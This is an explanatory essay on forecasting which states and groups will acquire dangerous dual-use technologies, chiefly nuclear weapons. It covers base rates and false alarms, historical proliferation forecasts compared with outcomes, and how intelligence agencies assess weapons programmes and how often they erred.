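# Predicting Which States and Groups Will Acquire Dangerous Dual-Use Technologies

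## What is being predicted, and why it is hard

Forecasters of weapons proliferation try to predict which states, companies or armed groups will obtain the means to kill on a large scale, and when. Governments have made such forecasts about nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and now also make them about biological weapons, chemical weapons and advanced artificial intelligence. The forecasts influence decisions about inspections, export controls, sanctions, alliances and occasionally war. Most of the evidence on the accuracy of such forecasts comes from nuclear weapons, because only the nuclear record is long enough to score.

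Nearly all the technologies at issue are dual-use, meaning equipment, material, knowledge or software that can serve both civilian purposes and weapons or other mass harm. The European Union's legal definition, summarised in EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, covers items with both civil and military uses and explicitly includes software. The examples in Guichet.lu's *Definition of dual-use items*, a Luxembourg government page, range from a computer of a certain capacity to a virus strain that exists in nature, such as Ebola. Governments cannot ban all these technologies without shutting laboratories and power stations, so they let most of them circulate and try to predict who will misuse them.

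In the nuclear case, the overlap lies in the fuel cycle, the chain of plants that prepare uranium for reactors and handle it afterwards. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb. Observers therefore often view civilian programmes with suspicion, as *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation "Danger Zone"* (2020) notes in its discussion of the "Nth country problem", the question of which state will acquire nuclear weapons next.

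### Five questions in one

"Which country is next?" combines separate questions about who could build the weapon, who wants it, who will try, who will succeed, and when. The answers may be different countries. Japan has had many of the technical means since the 1970s, a condition specialists call latency. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, judge that it could probably build weapons within months but find little public evidence that it plans to. Libya wanted weapons but had less ability to build them. Lavoy (2006), in *Nuclear Proliferation Over the Next Decade*, recounts that Muammar Qaddafi tried to buy finished weapons from China in the 1970s, then sought materials and technology from six other countries. He gave up after US intelligence blocked his purchases from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. A forecaster could have been right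 that Libya wanted the bomb and still wrong to predict that it would get one.

Pursuit is an actor's active effort to obtain a weapon or dangerous capability before it has one. Acquisition is the point at which the actor has a usable weapon or capability; for nuclear weapons, scholars usually date it by a first test or a first assembled device. Many states that pursue nuclear weapons never acquire them. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. So a bit more than half of the states that launched a programme succeeded, against about a third of those that at least explored one. Some scholars use one word for both steps. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, for example, uses "proliferation" to cover both pursuit and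 acquisition. That may suit the article's purpose, but a finding about the combined event can't be applied directly to a forecast of which actors will acquire weapons.

Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that a state's chance of acquiring nuclear weapons depends partly on how it pursues them. He distinguishes hedging (gathering the means while putting off the decision to build them), sprinting, hiding, and sheltered pursuit under the protection of a stronger patron. A forecast of success therefore needs evidence about the state's method as well as its motive and industrial capacity.

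### Capability and intent

Pakistan is the clearest short example. In 1965 its foreign minister, Zulfiqar Ali Bhutto, said publicly that Pakistan would build a bomb if India did. President Ayub Khan agreed that India's army was a serious threat but turned him down, preferring conventional arms and the American alliance. Pakistan then lost the 1971 war over Bangladesh, Bhutto came to power, and in early 1972 he started a bomb program, which produced a weapons capability in the 1980s. According to Lavoy, Pakistan had limited money and only rudimentary industry and science when the program began. An inventory of its laboratories in 1971 would have given an analyst almost no hint that Pakistan was about to decide to seek a bomb.

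Intent changed in months, then, while capability took a decade or so. Capability requires plants, material and trained people, which take years to assemble and leave traces that outsiders can photograph or count. A lost war or a new leader can change intent, and the evidence for it comes from speeches, policy debates, appointments and what spies overhear. Lavoy regards Bhutto's speeches of the 1960s as a clear indication of what he would do in office, but that is easier to see in hindsight. In 1965 Bhutto was a minister whose president had just overruled him, and most ministers in that position never get another chance to carry out their policy.

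A more accurate count of a government's nuclear material does not show what it intends to do with it. Open Nuclear Network (2026) bases this caution on American history, in which production of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion) exceeded defence needs. Estimates of North Korea's stock may likewise overstate the number of weapons it intends to field. Intent is also shifting in several countries. Levite and Dalton cite the Polish president's call for a security strategy "based on nuclear potential", South Korean politicians who want the technical means to build a bomb, and the Finnish parliament's removal, in June 2026, of a categorical legal ban on nuclear weapons. These developments required no new machines and do not amount to pursuit of a weapon.

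### Where the uncertainty comes from

The most basic difficulty is the shortage of cases. Lavoy finds that only one or two countries obtained nuclear weapons capabilities in each decade from the 1940s to the 1990s. With ten acquisitions in total, many rival explanations fit the record about equally well, and reclassifying one country can affect the results. Even the number of programmes is uncertain. The Belfer Center's summary of Bleek's paper gives seventeen, while a notice posted eleven days later by his other publisher gives sixteen. Forecasters have to fill the gap with assumptions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates whether new technology will be more useful for hiding programmes or for detecting them. Its authors describe the parameters behind its rate of opportunistic attempts as "based on plausibility rather than precedent", and they hold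 the deeper political causes constant.

States also hide what they are doing. Lavoy adds that technical signs become visible only well after a government has settled the political argument for a bomb, when it is harder to dissuade. Concealment can also make a state appear to have weapons it lacks. Saddam Hussein destroyed Iraq's stocks of banned weapons and hid the fact from inspectors, while his agents apparently went on buying suspicious equipment.

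Prediction is also hard because only a few people make the decision. Around the time of China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, the head of India's nuclear programme, Homi Bhabha, claimed that India could explode a device within 18 months of being ordered to. He put the cost of a 10-kiloton device at $368,000, roughly a tenth of more realistic figures. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri at first refused, but by early 1965 he had let Bhabha go ahead with design work. Both men died less than a year later, and the effort slowed. No measure of India's industry or its enemies could have accounted for those two deaths. The episode also shows that capability and intent are hard to separate, since Bhabha's exaggerated claims about India's capability changed what its politicians wanted.

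Civilian and military equipment can look the same, especially early on. Levite and Dalton compare a young nuclear programme to the lower slopes of a mountain, where casual hikers share the path with climbers bound for the summit. Purchases can also be hard to interpret. *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?* (Hymans, 2010) reports that around 2002 US analysts inferred a North Korean enrichment effort largely from imports of aluminium tubes. Tubes of the same type had led to greatly exaggerated estimates of Iraq's progress. The suspicion about North Korea was reasonable, since it does enrich uranium today, but the tubes were poor evidence of how far the work had got.

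Finally, nobody quite agrees on when a state has acquired the bomb. The traditional marker is a first nuclear test. Since the early 1990s many analysts have moved to an earlier one, the accumulation of a "significant quantity" of fissile material, notionally enough for one weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 of highly enriched uranium. Israel, which has never acknowledged its arsenal or openly tested a weapon, gets a different date from almost everyone:

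- The political scientists Jo and Gartzke choose 1966, when Israel was ready to assemble the components.
- Hymans puts operational weapons at probably 1973 and perhaps 1967.
- R Documentation's *nuclearWeaponStates*, a dataset for statistical software, has the date of the Vela incident, a flash that a US satellite recorded in 1979 and that many analysts suspect was a nuclear test.

Whether a prediction about North Korea was right depends on which marker of acquisition is used. In November 1993 a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal judgement agreed among the US intelligence agencies, gave a better-than-even chance that the country already had one or two nuclear weapons. Its first test, in 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, so little that Hymans still classed the country as unarmed. He also cites reports that documents from 2008 contradicted the American belief that North Korea had removed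 plutonium from its reactor before 1992. North Korea supplied those documents itself, but Hymans thinks 18,000 technical pages would be very hard to fake. Lavoy, writing in 2006, lists North Korea among the countries that acquired nuclear weapons in the 1990s. Someone who predicted in 1990 that North Korea would have the bomb by 2000 was therefore right by Lavoy's count but wrong by Hymans's.

Hymans would keep a nuclear test as the marker of acquisition and ask, for each state that has not tested, what reasons it might have to skip one. He concedes that a test is not necessary, since the United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing that design. Forecasts on other subjects are also hard to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to mark right or wrong, and that even a precise one may be hard to check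 because the facts stay secret or the available information is unreliable.

### Why most alarms are false

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a comparable group of cases. For nuclear programmes it is low. Bleek's 17 launches over about eight decades average roughly two per decade, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, chose to study proliferation partly because it changes so rarely. When the base rate is low, even a good warning sign can produce mostly false alarms, as the following hypothetical example shows.

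Suppose that 40 states are technically able to start a nuclear weapons programme and that 2 of them will do so this decade. An indicator, such as a pattern of purchases, correctly flags 90% of the states that will start one and wrongly flags 10% of those that won't. Averaged over many such decades, it flags 1.8 of the 2 states that will start a programme and 3.8 of the 38 that won't, so about 32% of its alarms are correct.

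A false positive is a predicted acquisition that does not happen, and a false negative is an acquisition that the forecaster did not predict. Here, the terms apply to the start of a programme instead. If *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of real cases that the indicator flags, and *f* is the share of other cases that it flags, then the fraction of flags that are correct is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

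| States that will start, of 40 | Wrongly flagged share of the rest | Real cases flagged | False cases flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1.8 | 3.8 | 32% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.9 | 3.9 | 19% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 49% |

Halving the base rate cuts the share of alarms that are correct from about a third to less than a fifth, although the indicator is no worse. With two real cases, catching both would raise that share only from 32% to 34%. Reducing false alarms would help far more, because nearly all the states are ones that will not start a programme. The indicator is more reliable when it does not flag a state than when it does, since fewer than 1% of unflagged states go on to start a programme. Real analysts also have to estimate the 90% catch rate and the 10% false-alarm rate. If they estimate the catch rate from 17 historical programmes, one case more or less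 changes it by about six percentage points.

### What each mistake costs

A missed programme can leave neighbours facing a nuclear-armed rival with no time to respond. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response, which might be a few extra inspections, an embargo that damages a civilian industry, or a war. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, writes in his foreword to Levite and Dalton's essay that the American record is mostly good but that the consequences of the failures, Iraq among them, were profound. An earlier false alarm had even larger effects, because it helped to produce the first nuclear power. Wellerstein writes that the United States began its own bomb programme out of fear of a German one, and that by the end of 1944 the Americans had discovered that the German effort was insubstantial, but they carried on.

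If a missed programme would do much more damage than a needless response, it can make sense to act on an alarm that is probably false. If the damage would be four times as great, and the response would stop a real programme, acting is justified whenever the chance that the alarm is right exceeds one in five. The 32% alarm meets that threshold and the 19% alarm does not, so halving the base rate reverses the sensible decision even though the indicator's evidence about the state is unchanged. The threshold also depends on the response, so a request for extra inspections makes sense at odds far too low to justify an air strike.

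Disputes that sound technical are often about this threshold. Hymans and Gratias compare two red lines for Iran. Barack Obama drew his at an Iranian weapon, while the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew his earlier, at the capability to make one. The earlier line has roots in the work of the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who argued that a state able to assemble a bomb within days or weeks in effect already has one, because nobody could react in time. Hymans replies that turning the material into a working weapon takes longer than Wohlstetter assumed, and that treating the material as the bomb might tempt more states to claim nuclear status by acquiring the material alone. The disagreement therefore depends largely on breakout time to a finished weapon, the estimated time an actor would need to make one once it decided to.

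A forecaster's job is to estimate the probability accurately, and a scoring rule such as the Brier score penalises both overestimating and underestimating the danger. A policymaker also has to weigh the harm each mistake would do, and may reasonably act on a danger that will probably not materialise. That caution becomes a problem when it changes the estimate itself. The 1993 judgement on North Korea was a better-than-even chance, but by 2002 the CIA was telling Congress that the country "has one and possibly two weapons", without giving odds. Forecasts also become harder to score later, because a warning that prompts successful pressure can look like a false positive.

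The evidence on how well people make these predictions includes old forecasts of nuclear spread, the judgements of intelligence agencies, the physical traces of weapons work, statistical models, and scored forecasts by experts and crowds. There are also sparser records on terrorist groups, biological and chemical weapons, and AI.

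## Past predictions of nuclear spread and what happened

Nine states have nuclear weapons today (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea). A tenth, South Africa, built six bombs and then dismantled them. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, compared six decades of US intelligence estimates and published expert forecasts with events, and found that forecasters usually expected too many nuclear states too soon. He calculates that the world would have had at least 19 nuclear powers by the time he wrote if every country forecasters had ever ranked among the leading suspects had built the bomb. His survey uses declassified American documents and writing in English. The US government has released few of its estimates from after 1991, so for the later period he relies mainly on forecasts by academics and research institutes.

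### Industrial countries first, 1957 to 1963

From 1957, US intelligence agencies regularly estimated which countries might acquire nuclear weapons next. That year they judged that Canada, France and Sweden could each produce weapons within a decade without outside help, though they thought Canada was the least inclined to try. France tested a bomb in 1960. Most chronologies list China and Israel as the next two states to acquire weapons. The agencies had put both near the bottom of their list because they judged that either would need major foreign help to make even one weapon within ten years. Both got help, China from the Soviet Union and Israel from France, so the ranking was wrong even though the technical judgement behind it was reasonable.

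In 1960 the National Planning Association, a private American research body, published the most systematic forecast of the period. The association graded countries on measures of industry and technology and concluded that 12 could make two to four plutonium weapons within five years. Eight more had the money and the political will but too few trained people, and another six had the skills but not the money. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were not among the 26. The grading mostly measured what a country was able to build. Yusuf found no other forecast that set out its method, apart from the study's 1961 update.

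In February 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy in a memorandum that at least eight new nuclear powers might emerge within a decade, and that many more might follow because the cost of making the weapons could fall by a factor of two to five. He rated China's motivation to acquire them as high, Israel's and Egypt's as moderate to high, West Germany's as moderate, and that of the other countries on his list as low or unclear. These ratings were more accurate than the list. By 1973 the only new nuclear states were China and, probably, Israel. India and South Africa, whose motivation he had rated low or unclear, became nuclear states later.

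A month after McNamara's memorandum, Kennedy warned at a press conference that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s. He didn't mention states' motives, which Yusuf thinks heightened alarm among outside experts. The number can't have come only from the memorandum, because Kennedy had already spoken of China and 10 to 20 other countries in a presidential debate in October 1960.

### Attention turns to developing countries

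Until 1964 most analysts thought that building a bomb required advanced industry, so they looked for new nuclear powers in Europe, Canada and Japan. China's test that October showed that a poor country could build one if its government wanted it enough. In 1966 the US agencies removed every developed country from their list of the most likely candidates. They thought that only India could build a bomb in the next several years, and that Pakistan, South Africa and Egypt were further off and would need outside help.

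Outside government, the British analyst Leonard Beaton changed his mind in the other direction and became more pessimistic. In 1962 he and John Maddox published a table of ten countries, giving the date by which each could build a bomb and describing its political mood. They marked only China and West Germany as leaning towards nuclear weapons, and only India and Israel as creating an option to build them. All but West Germany later acquired weapons, and none of the other six countries did. But Beaton and Maddox had expected India and Israel to keep abstaining. In 1966, after China's first nuclear test, Beaton forecast that there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995.

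India's 1974 test also prompted CIA analysts to list ten more countries the next year as having the potential and the incentives to develop nuclear explosives. They suggested that the most realistic policy was to "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts". Forecasters also began to consider chains of proliferation, in which one state's bomb would push its neighbours to build their own. The American analysts Lewis Dunn and William Overholt sketched five possible chains in 1977. According to Yusuf, analysts hardly ever applied this idea to rich countries. For Europe, they imagined at most that Sweden might follow West Germany or Switzerland.

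Analysts had once thought Japan was almost certain to acquire nuclear weapons, but by the early 1980s they considered it unlikely, and most expected Brazil and Argentina to stop short of building them. After the Cold War, nearly all the states under suspicion were in Asia. The exposure of A. Q. Khan's smuggling network in 2003 made forecasts more pessimistic again. Joseph Cirincione, an American analyst, later wrote that the Middle East could have five nuclear-armed states within ten years of the first state's decision to build, and that the situation in north-east Asia could change in five. He was describing what was technically possible and did not claim that these governments intended it.

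| Forecast | Horizon | Countries or number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US estimate, 1957 | 10 years | Canada, France, Sweden; then West Germany or a joint European effort; Japan to start slowly | France in 1960; China and Israel came from the bottom group |
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 5 years | Belgium, Canada, China, Czechoslovakia, France, East and West Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland | France and China in time; India in 1974; the other nine never |
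| US estimate, 1960 | 2 to 8 years | China by 1962–64; a joint European effort in 3–6 years, West Germany in 6–8, Sweden in 7–8 | China in 1964; none of the others |
| McNamara, February 1963 | 10 years | Australia, China, West Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Africa, Sweden | China and probably Israel in time; India and South Africa later |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | The 1970s | 15 to 25 states | At most eight by about 1980, counting Israel, India and South Africa |
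| US estimate, 1966 | Several years | India; later Pakistan, South Africa, Egypt | All but Egypt, India in 1974 |
| Beaton, 1966 | 1995 | 32 states | Seven or eight in the mid-1990s, apart from ex-Soviet states returning their weapons |
| CIA, 1975 | None given | Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Libya, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Taiwan | Pakistan and South Africa |
| Dunn and Overholt, 1977 | None given | Five possible chains through 22 countries | Pakistan; India and Israel were already at or past the threshold |
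| Cirincione, about 2007 | 5 to 10 years from a first decision | Up to five states in the Middle East; others in north-east Asia | No neighbour followed North Korea's test of 2006 |

The short lists did best. Three of the four countries named in 1966 eventually got nuclear weapons, compared with two of the ten named in 1975 and two of the 24 that Yusuf names from Beaton's forecast. Yusuf adds that every state that acquired the bomb had appeared on some list beforehand. That is true only if later lists count, because none of the 1957 to 1977 lists in the table includes North Korea, which forecasters named regularly only after the Cold War.

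The accuracy of the CIA's 1975 list also depends on what it was meant to predict. *The Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas 2011) reproduces a count of 38 states that had engaged in some military nuclear activity, and it includes all ten countries on the CIA's list. The list was therefore an excellent guide to which governments had some interest in a bomb, though only two of the ten became nuclear powers.

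### Why forecasters expected too many

Yusuf's main explanation is that forecasters confused the ability to build a bomb with the wish to have one. The British politician Denis Healey, later defence minister, wrote in March 1960 that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. But according to Beaton and Maddox, Canada had been able to make them since 1957, and it had not done so. Yusuf's criticism applies better to Healey, the National Planning Association and Kennedy's press conference than to the intelligence agencies. In 1960 the agencies named seven countries, including Italy, Norway and Australia, that they thought would be able to build weapons but had no interest in doing so.

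Sweden is a harder case because accounts of its nuclear activities differ. Yusuf lists it with Japan and West Germany as one of the three most obvious errors in the predictions, and says that none of the European countries that abstained had started a weapons programme. Pelopidas, however, reports that Sweden and Switzerland engaged in military nuclear activities before stopping short of a bomb. In 1962 Beaton and Maddox described Sweden as hostile to a national nuclear force "but in dispute". The forecasters had noticed a real argument inside Sweden but wrongly predicted its outcome.

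Pelopidas puts more weight on language. In April 1961 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied the word "proliferation" to nuclear weapons. Earlier writers had used "dissemination". Biologists use "proliferation" for cells that multiply by division, and doctors have associated it with cancer since the early twentieth century. Pelopidas argues that the metaphor brought three beliefs with it: that the spread is a disease, that it sustains itself without anyone's decision, and that one case sets off the next. He tests each belief against the historical record.

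- States recover from the supposed disease. South Africa disarmed, Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned the Soviet weapons on their soil to Russia.
- Technology spread for decades while weapons programmes failed more often, and the recent successes took longer than the early ones.
- Egypt began a weapons programme in the 1950s, when outsiders knew little of Israel's and the Egyptian army was the stronger. It gave up in the early 1970s, after losing the 1967 war, with Israel's programme better known and no confirmed Soviet promise of protection.

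Egypt is strong evidence that nuclear weapons don't spread automatically from one state to the next, because it stopped pursuing a bomb even as nearly all the pressures to build one grew. But some states did respond to their rivals. India began design work soon after China's test, and Bhutto had said that Pakistan would follow India. Forecasters wrongly expected South Asia's pattern to occur everywhere, and much faster.

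One of Pelopidas's supporting arguments is weaker. He notes that more states ended their nuclear activities after acquiring a research reactor than before, and infers that a reactor does not make a bomb more likely. This doesn't follow, because if most of the interested states had reactors, most of those that stopped would have had them too. A better test would compare the share of states with reactors that went on to build a weapon with the share of states without reactors that did.

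The metaphor also cannot explain the first wave of forecasts, because the 1957 estimate, the National Planning Association's study and Kennedy's remark in the 1960 debate all came before Wohlstetter's article. Pelopidas calls the metaphor the core of the mistaken view but not its only source. The metaphor may have helped the error persist after 1964, when analysts had several cases of restraint to learn from.

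His argument is stronger on the states that gave up nuclear weapons. By his count, which leaves out India and Pakistan, the number of states with nuclear weapons on their territory fell from ten to six between 1991 and 1996. Experts tended to treat such reversals as exceptions or to doubt them. After South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its arsenal, US intelligence agencies stayed suspicious long after the inspectors had finished. Analysts remember the states that built a bomb unexpectedly and forget those that were expected to build one but didn't, so their estimates of the base rate drift upwards.

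Pelopidas counts 28 states that abandoned their nuclear ambitions and ten that acquired weapons, and concludes that giving up is more common. That conclusion depends on including states that did little more than explore the idea. Bleek uses a narrower definition and counts only seven states that launched a programme and then failed or stopped, compared with the same ten that succeeded. A forecaster should therefore be much more worried about a country with an active programme than the ratio of 28 to ten suggests.

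Some critics suspect that forecasters exaggerate because alarm brings them attention, money or support for a policy. There is little evidence for this. Yusuf found no sign that US agencies changed their estimates to suit the administration in power, and none of the big reversals coincided with a change of party in the White House. This comparison would reveal analysts who wrote to please a particular president, but not a steady incentive to warn, such as the fear of failing to foresee a bomb, because that would be present under every president. The closest thing to an example in his survey is a 1998 Israeli intelligence forecast that one to two thousand ballistic missiles could threaten the country by 2010, made when the defence establishment was trying to justify a missile defence system.

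### East Asia as a test

Japan and South Korea are the longest-running test of the chain-reaction theory. Realist scholars and policymakers long held that one state's bomb would inevitably lead others in its region to follow, according to East Asia Forum's *What explains nuclear choices in East Asia* (2017). Neither Japan nor South Korea has acquired nuclear weapons, although their neighbours the Soviet Union, China and North Korea all did. Forecasters predicted a Japanese bomb in 1957, 1960 and 1963. In the 1970s several called one certain unless the United States renewed its protection of Japan, and the political scientist Christopher Layne predicted one again in 1993. In *Prognosticating Proliferation in Asia*, Dalton (2017) thought that after the 2015 Iran nuclear deal most forecasters would probably pick South Korea as the next nuclear state.

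The political scientist Etel Solingen's book *Nuclear Logics* (2007) compares East Asia with the Middle East. She argues that East Asian leaders staked their political survival on economic growth through trade and foreign investment, which a bomb programme would have put at risk, while several Middle Eastern leaders depended much less on the world economy. She emphasises how a country's rulers stay in power more than who its neighbours are. Pelopidas notes that she still occasionally expresses fear of a chain reaction in South-East Asia.

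East Asia shows that having nuclear neighbours is not enough to make a state build the bomb. It is less helpful for deciding whether Solingen's explanation or the American alliance better accounts for restraint, because Japan and South Korea had both export economies and US protection. Cases where these two factors did not occur together are more informative. Britain and France built weapons under American protection, and Egypt stopped pursuing them without a confirmed guarantee from any state, so protection is neither sufficient nor necessary for restraint.

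### Did the warnings defeat themselves?

Defenders of forecasts like Kennedy's reply that the predictions were wrong because governments acted on them. Alarm about the spread of nuclear weapons encouraged the partial test ban of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. It also gave the United States a reason to keep its promises to defend allies and to press those allies not to build nuclear weapons.

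The documents give the reply some support. McNamara's memorandum, "The Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons with and without a Test Ban Agreement", compared two futures, and it would be fair to judge it on its forecast for the one governments then chose. In 1960 the US agencies said that interested European countries would hold back as long as American guarantees stayed credible. Yusuf thinks such estimates may well have encouraged Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, to pursue arms control.

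Other evidence counts against this explanation. Yusuf found no forecaster who thought the spread could be stopped, and even the optimists hoped only to slow it. A forecaster who said policy could at best delay the emergence of 30 nuclear states can't easily take credit if policy prevented 20 of them. American promises also became less firm when they should have mattered most. In 1959 Christian Herter, a senior US official, said publicly that he could not conceive of a nuclear war unless the United States itself faced devastation, and in 1961 Kennedy said he wanted to rely more on non-nuclear weapons. West Germany and Italy did not respond by building their own nuclear weapons.

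Bleek's count puts a rough limit on how many nuclear states direct pressure could have prevented. If outside pressure stopped all seven of the launched programmes that produced no weapon, there would have been 17 nuclear states over eight decades without it, about half the number Beaton forecast for 1995. To explain the remaining gap, the treaty and the guarantees would have to have kept another 15 governments from starting programmes. They may have discouraged some, but there is little evidence of why a government never started one.

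The reply can also become impossible to refute, because forecasters can say they were right if the bomb spreads and credit policy if it doesn't. Pelopidas similarly complains that belief in an inevitable spread makes past policies look at least partly successful whatever happened. Conditional warnings are especially hard to score when the condition is vague. An undated volume from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, warns that a much more nuclear East Asia is likely "unless proper actions are taken now", and adds that its projections are not predictions. Unless the proper actions are specified, no outcome could count against the warning.

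To show that a warning succeeded, a historian would need evidence that the government was working towards a bomb before anyone intervened, that the warning caused the intervention, and that the intervention made the government stop. Evidence for the first can come from purchases and programme records, and for the second from dated memoranda in the country that issued the warning. Showing the third requires the target government's own papers, or at least a close match between a specific threat and a specific reversal. Comparison with a similar state that nobody pressured also helps.

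South Korea in the 1970s meets some of these conditions. Its authoritarian government ran a secret nuclear programme, as did Taiwan's, according to The Cipher Brief's *Proliferation the Danger Signs*, so the CIA was right to suspect both. In the mid-1970s the United States pressed Seoul to abandon buying a French plant for extracting plutonium, and Seoul cancelled the purchase in January 1976. This is good evidence that pressure removed one route to a bomb, but much weaker evidence that the forecast did, because the CIA produced its list of ten in December 1975, only weeks before the cancellation. Earlier secret reports on South Korea may have mattered more. India's test could also have prompted both the forecast and the pressure, in which case Washington might have acted the same way without the list.

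## How intelligence agencies judge weapons programmes, and how often they were wrong

Governments that want to stop a weapons programme early need to know what it is for, how far it has got and what its leaders will do next. Intelligence agencies combine several kinds of evidence because each kind leaves something out. A human source may know what leaders intend, but may also lie, exaggerate or know only a small part of the work. Intercepted messages help only if officials discuss the programme on a monitored channel. Satellite pictures show buildings and lorries but often not their purpose, and purchase records list goods that usually have civilian uses too. Inspectors can take samples and count material, but mostly in places the inspected government has agreed to open.

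Several of these methods failed at Argentina's secret uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. In *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, Bollfrass compares American, British and West German assessments of the Argentine and Indian nuclear programmes from the 1960s to the 1980s. He quotes a former Argentine official who said the US embassy's nuclear attaché asked to inspect the site because of satellite pictures, but the Argentines camouflaged everything and the attaché left without talking to anyone. American assessments did not mention the plant before Argentina's president announced it in November 1983, although the CIA later claimed to have known of it since 1981. American analysts were probably right, however, when they judged in 1982 that Argentina had little military use for a bomb.

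### From evidence to an estimate

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, sets the rules for weighing such evidence in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Under the directive, analysts should separate what their sources reported from what they themselves assumed, and explain how the conclusion would change if an important assumption proved wrong. They should also assess plausible rival explanations and name future signs that would make one of them more or less likely.

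Analysts make a mistake when they choose the most likely explanation and ignore the others. If three explanations of a purchase have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, an analyst who keeps only the first has a 50% chance of being wrong. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, which draws on nearly 400 declassified estimates, criticises common analytic methods for being designed to eliminate uncertainty rather than measure it.

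For a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies traditionally send written contributions to a central office, which drafts the estimate. Specialists from the agencies then argue over the text. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s and 1960s, describes this process in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) and explains why he came to want fixed meanings for words of probability. A 1951 estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a State Department official had taken it to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

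The directive now gives each phrase a range:

| Phrase | Permitted alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

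The ranges prevent misunderstandings as large as the one over Yugoslavia, but some are wide. "Likely" covers probabilities from slightly over 50% to 80%. A minister who would act at 70% but not at 60% can't tell from the word alone whether to act.

Analysts may add a confidence level, usually high, moderate or low, which describes how good the basis for the judgement is. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a country might also put the chance of a coup there at 50%, but with low confidence, because one good report could change the figure a lot.

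Likelihood and confidence are hard to keep apart in practice. The National Intelligence University, which educates US intelligence officers, argued in a paper released in 2024 that the same factors, such as the quality of the sources, influence both. It gave the example of saying that one country will "almost certainly" invade another and then declaring low confidence, which it called nonsensical. Analysts with poor evidence shouldn't be almost certain. The university added that the agencies apply different criteria for each confidence level and appear to choose "moderate" by default. Senior readers found it confusing when a likelihood and a confidence level appeared in the same sentence. The 2015 directive forbids combining them that way, but it still doesn't define the three confidence levels.

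The directive also requires analysts to tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. In a National Intelligence Estimate, an agency that rejects a judgement can put its own view in the text or a footnote, under its own name. Under another of the directive's rules, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. West Germany's foreign intelligence service came close to doing that with India. According to Bollfrass, it had detailed technical knowledge and human sources but reported facts with little analysis, so it made few judgements that could prove wrong.

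### How often the estimates were wrong

Jervis, in *Why Intelligence Fails*, treats an intelligence failure as a mismatch between an estimate and what later information reveals. These mismatches are hard to count because one estimate can contain dozens of judgements, some of them trivial and others impossible to check. Smith, in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, recalls that trainees always asked him for the CIA's score, and that his answers were vague and unconvincing.

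The best-known attempt to count the errors for nuclear programmes is *Misunderestimation* (2006), by the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount. They examined 16 of the 25 states that they list as having apparently tried to develop nuclear weapons. They classed American estimates of the states' progress as too high, too low or correct, and found that overestimates were much more frequent than either underestimates or correct estimates. *Weapons grade*, Koch's 2010 magazine profile of Montgomery's work, reports nine overestimates among 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. The nine include Libya, North Korea and Iran.

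Montgomery and Mount tested explanations based on policy, culture, organisations and institutions. All four contributed, but policy mattered most. Montgomery concluded that existing policy towards a country often distorted what analysts said about it. His main recommendation was to separate intelligence work from policymaking.

Later evidence weakened Montgomery's example of North Korea. In the early 2000s, as relations worsened, American agencies warned that the country had stepped up an effort to enrich uranium. Montgomery considered the claim dubious and noted that the warnings followed the change in policy. In November 2010, a few months after he presented his analysis, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant. The warnings may still have overstated how advanced the effort was in 2002, but it was real, and an estimate that seems too high can look much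 more accurate once new evidence appears.

Giving each country a single verdict also hides how the errors changed over time. British and American analysts overestimated how quickly India could build weapons in the 1960s, underestimated its willingness to test a device in the early 1970s, and overestimated its desire for an arsenal after the test. The sample is also small enough that reclassifying two of the nine overestimates would leave seven of 16, which is less than half.

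Other counts give quite different results:

| Work | What it scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Montgomery and Mount, with the count from Koch | US estimates of 16 countries' programmes | Nine too high |
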